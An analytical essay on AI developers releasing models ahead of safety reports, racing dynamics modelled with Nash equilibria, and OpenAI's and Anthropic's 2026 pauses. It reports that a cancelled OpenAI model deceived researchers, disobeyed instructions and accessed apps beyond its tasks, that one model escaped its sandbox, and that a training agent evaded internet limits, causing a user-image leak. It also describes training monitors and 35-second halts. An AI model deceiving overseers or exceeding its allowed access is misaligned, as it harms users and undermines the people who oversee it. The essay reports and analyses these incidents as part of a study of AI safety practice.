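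Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the 25 March release. This late access is more troubling than the late model card, because a late card can still report tests done in time, while testers who get the model after the public can't affect the decision to release it. Google had promised to involve independent testers "as appropriate", so it has some room to argue that it kept its word.

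### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He worked for a competitor, but his question about whether xAI had done the tests properly was a fair one.

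Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion on a political subject. They also found that when they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI corrected both faults by changing the model's instructions. Its testers could have found either fault by asking one short question, so these faults are better evidence of hasty testing than the missing report is.

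xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not published a report, so either its reporter missed the card or the card appeared later than its date. The results show why a report mattered. On a test of practical virology problems, where human experts scored 22%, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% depending on the version. xAI had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, but it described the versions "now available to our customers". Readers therefore can't tell whether the filters were working on 9 July. Six weeks without filters would have been much worse than six weeks without a document.

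Microsoft ran its own tests on Grok 4 and still sold it through its cloud, but warned customers that it was more likely to produce harmful content than other models Microsoft sold directly. A distributor can therefore inform the public about a model's faults even when the developer hasn't.

xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately broke it with a coding model, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported. A month later California passed SB 53, a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' risks, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

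xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk had announced only in late June that staff at SpaceX and Tesla were trying the model, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* reported. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the launch. The card compares Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI opened to the public on 9 July, so SpaceXAI probably did some of the work on the card after the launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken SB 53 by launching without a report, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

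SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, the day the model was released. According to the card's change log, five days later the company corrected the results of several tests, including those on self-harm and honesty. These corrections suggest that the card may have been rushed, even though it came out on time.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
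| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (details on 28 April) | 22 days (34 for details) |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

SpaceXAI's finances had changed by the time it released Grok 4.5. According to a trade site report, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), the company earned more than 95% of its revenue by renting chips to Google and Anthropic. If that is right, it hardly needed Grok's sales to cover its expenses that summer. But SpaceX had listed its shares in June, and a new model could please its investors.

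xAI may also simply dislike disclosure. It has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, on the grounds that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. A company with that attitude might publish little about its models even if it had tested them for a year.

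### What the comparison can show

Developers with and without an outside corporate partner have published safety reports late. OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, took 22 days to publish a report on its research tool, Deep Research, the same time Google took with Gemini. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI, too, of breaking SB 53, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Meta, which pays for its own models, published a model card for Llama 4 with about as little detail as Google's first one.

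These cases show that developers can release models ahead of their safety reports even without financing from outside partners. Partner funding could still make a difference. If it typically shortened testing by two weeks, nobody could detect the effect in a handful of releases by companies that also differ in size, leadership and attitude to publicity. The cases also don't show how often self-financed developers publish safety reports late, because Google and xAI are in the comparison only because critics noticed their lapses.

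The gap between release and report is also a poor measure of how long a developer spent on testing. One developer could test for four months and publish its results a month late, while another could test for a week and publish on release day. Grok 4's obvious faults and the British institute's late access to Gemini are stronger evidence of haste than the dates in the table, but neither shows how long the developer's own safety team had.

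### Competition as a rival explanation

Competition could explain why developers with such different finances behave alike. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure when it updated its safety framework in April 2025. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta all released models in the same week, although that may have been a coincidence. Competition with Google also explains Microsoft's hurried Bing launch better than Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI does.

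Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then matters, because the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

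A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two are equal when

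s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team can gain by changing its own safety alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. A higher μ leads to more, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little.

The table applies the authors' formulas to an example with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with 2 teams | Risk of disaster with 5 teams |
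|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions to stay ahead. AI developers know a good deal about each other. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compares the model's test scores with those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

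Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model fits the releases of 2025 only loosely, because it describes one race with one winner. Google and xAI were selling chatbots in a market where several companies could succeed, and each could release a better version a few months later. The model also assumes that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The faults in Grok 4 mostly embarrassed xAI, and a company harmed by its own failures has more reason to test than a team in the model does.

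The assumptions fit better if one developer might soon gain a decisive lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies facing uncertain and possibly disastrous results would normally do well to wait, but that they deploy early if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone would share in the catastrophe, however large it might be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves the racers' interests, arguing that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too.

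### How partner money could change the race

Partner funding and competition overlap as explanations, because partners fund some of the competitors. Without investment from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have been able to train leading models, and Google would have had fewer rivals pushing it to release quickly. In the example, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when everyone's capability is known. Partner funding could therefore have hastened the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro even though no partner financed it.

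Partners can also raise the prize, for example by promising more chips and money to whichever developer is ahead. Suppose winning is worth 2 to a team, coming second is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A team then loses half the prize if a rival wins, so e is 0.5, and five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, face a 20% risk of disaster. If a partner's promise makes winning worth 3, e rises to two-thirds and the risk doubles to 40%.

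Money can reduce the risk if it makes computing power matter more than skipped tests. With five teams, no knowledge of capabilities and e = 1, doubling μ (the importance of capability relative to skipped tests) from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The money helps only if the extra computing power separates the teams. If partners give every developer about the same amount, the leaders stay close and each still has a reason to cut its testing.

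Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams or giving them common aims to make the race safer. Shared ownership aligns teams' aims a little. Google, for example, has a stake in Anthropic, so it gains something when Claude succeeds. If every team received 15% of the value of a rival's success, e would fall from 1 to 0.85 and the 60% risk would fall to about 53%, a much smaller change than the one from adding three competitors.

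## Models and training runs held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and they compete with companies that release models quickly. Yet in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its launch, and Anthropic postponed a training run and some releases.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the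 tasks they gave it. The New York Times also reported that the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, gave the same reason. It is unclear whether the executives made the decision themselves or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee required it.

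OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Gangwar wrote that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Customers can't leave an agent to work alone if it lies about what it has done or uses apps without permission. OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and the FTC was investigating the company. Another scandal could have hurt it more than a late model. But xAI had released Grok 4 with faults that users found almost at once, so a developer in OpenAI's position might well have launched anyway.

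The cancellation probably cost OpenAI little in sales, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and could keep selling it. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been due in October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, so customers waited two to six and a half weeks longer for a better model. OpenAI was earning about $3.3 billion a month in August. If the cancelled model would have raised that by 5%, a figure invented for illustration, OpenAI lost between $80 million and $250 million.

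The timing was still awkward, because OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion from private investors that September and a successful launch in October would have helped. But Amazon had finished paying its $50 billion in July, so OpenAI could cancel the model without putting that money at risk.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI had also stopped training some unfinished models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused work on its most advanced models after one escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment. According to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (新智元, 2026), Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This may have been a continuation of the August pause or a separate one.

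The September pause followed several safety incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). In one, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before, so the pause was partly meant to fix these problems. It also did not restrict current sales, and OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models that same month.

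On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results.) OpenAI's stated aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

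By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards among research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

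These safeguards may cost OpenAI more than the cancelled launch did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to $1 billion of computing a month, the monitoring would cost $200 million a month for as long as OpenAI kept it running. Such ongoing spending is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to pay for safety than a single cancellation is.

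### What Anthropic postponed

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's measures in an essay on 30 November. Some news reports treated two of them as a single measure. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, some of which it had finished or nearly finished.

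Anthropic delayed the training so that it would have time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

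The release pause has no end date. Anthropic will resume general releases when it has improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

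A reader on LessWrong asked whether the training delay was only a natural gap between two runs, when Anthropic would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Anthropic would have little reason to take so many people off the teams that build its models if it were only waiting for its next run.

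The extra work has had some results. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

### What each kind of delay costs

The hypothetical developer in the first section loses $0.8 billion if it holds back a finished model for a month. It has to pay for all its computing, but recovers half the value of any the model doesn't use. It could instead sell the model only to vetted customers, who would bring in 40% of the usual sales and use 40% of the computing. It could also postpone a training run for which it has reserved $0.4 billion of computing a month.

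| Measure, for one month | Immediate cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a finished model | $0.8bn | Little, unless customers leave for good |
| Sell it only to vetted customers | $0.48bn | Little, unless other customers leave for good |
| Postpone a training run | $0.2bn | Up to $0.8bn if the release is also a month late |
| Limit employees' use of a model | No lost sales | Slower research |

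A training delay costs little at first because the developer has nothing new to sell yet. It can eventually cost more than a release delay if the developer never makes up the lost time and a competitor's next model arrives on schedule.

Postponing the run may have cost Anthropic almost nothing at first. If it could use the chips reserved for pretraining to run experiments or serve customers, it could rent less of the expensive short-term capacity that contributed to its third-quarter loss. Its minimum payments to cloud partners would stay the same, but its total bill might fall for a few weeks.

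The release pause is probably more expensive. Anthropic's current models remain on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted of the training delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company therefore loses only the extra sales that new models would have brought. Its revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If the new models would have added 10% (another invented figure), each month of the pause costs about $570 million in revenue. That is less than 0.5% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. The pause would cost Anthropic more if it lasted long enough for customers to move to OpenAI's models.

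### How six weeks becomes two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A model's abilities depend partly on the size of its pretraining run and partly on better methods, which researchers can keep developing on existing models. When the postponed run starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November. As a simplified illustration (not the group's own calculation), if overall progress continues at 94% of its normal speed for the 42 days, Anthropic would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.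 AI also does some of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported.

A second measure in Amodei's essay would slow progress more than the six-week training delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model, and each model helps build the next, while the training delay happens only once.

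These forecasts are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can measure well. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to consider a six-week delay inadequate. But its distinction between stopping one run and slowing research is sound whatever the exact figures.

The two or three days also don't measure the delay's value for safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay reduces the danger even if the next model is almost as capable on any given date as it would have been otherwise.

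### How partners and investors responded

No partner's payment seems to have depended on either company going ahead. Six weeks without a pretraining run would not directly affect the sales and capacity targets in Anthropic's funding from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft probably had little to lose from OpenAI's cancellation because its revenue share was capped. Neither company has announced any contractual penalty. Nolan's account of the response to Anthropic's announcement mentions no objection from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, though a partner could have complained privately.

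Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, so its partners had no immediate loss. The Straits Times reported a gain of about 8% in early trading, which would have added roughly $130 billion to the company's value and around $20 billion, on paper, to Amazon's holding.

But investors may have bought for reasons other than to reward caution. Nolan also reported weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who believed the rumours might have bought shares because they thought Anthropic's models were ahead. The price had also fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.

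### Whether they would slow down alone

Amodei doesn't want Anthropic alone to stop developing AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Otherwise, he wants it to take limited steps alone and encourage competitors to copy them, while governments require more of everyone.

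Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days as a rule for all developers, but his own company, Anthropic, has adopted 14 days. The shorter period gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic will go without a law. The Straits Times attributed the difference partly to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. Competition would explain it equally well, because a developer that waits alone gives its rivals a lead that a common rule would prevent.

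OpenAI has made a similar argument about competition. According to 新智元, Altman and Brockman wrote that when OpenAI makes important safety decisions, it often doesn't know whether other laboratories are keeping to the same standards. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's abilities and prove they have adequate safeguards before going further (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives.

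Each company has therefore slowed down on its own for weeks, and both want others to join them before they do much more. Waiting for others is reasonable if a competitor would use the time to build something more dangerous, but it is also convenient, because a company can keep earning money while it waits for an agreement that may never come.

### Did the developers resist financial pressure?

OpenAI's cancellation is fairly good evidence that a developer can put safety ahead of a launch. The company was raising money and planning a stock market listing, and it had a finished product that people expected to be a major improvement. Anthropic paused releases without knowing when they would resume, and it transferred staff who could have been improving its next model. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead many times for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in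 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

The known costs were small, however. OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement for the cancelled model within weeks. Anthropic had ample cash when it announced its delay, 11 days after completing what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described as the largest initial public offering on record. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had objected in September that Amodei was worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to postpone the listing. That same month, Amodei had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

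On balance, the evidence suggests that developers will accept short, affordable delays. It doesn't show that they would refuse a more expensive one, because neither company had to choose between holding back a dangerous model and receiving a payment it badly needed.

The two decisions are also weak evidence about the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, because executives seem to have supported both, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust had to overrule anyone. Anthropic's founders also control enough votes to ignore dissatisfied shareholders, whether they delay or hurry.

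Anthropic may soon face a harder decision. It has promised to extend the training delay if its security and alignment are still inadequate in January. By then, the release pause may have cost it months of new sales. It will still have to pay its computing bills, and its shareholders will be able to compare its growth with OpenAI's.
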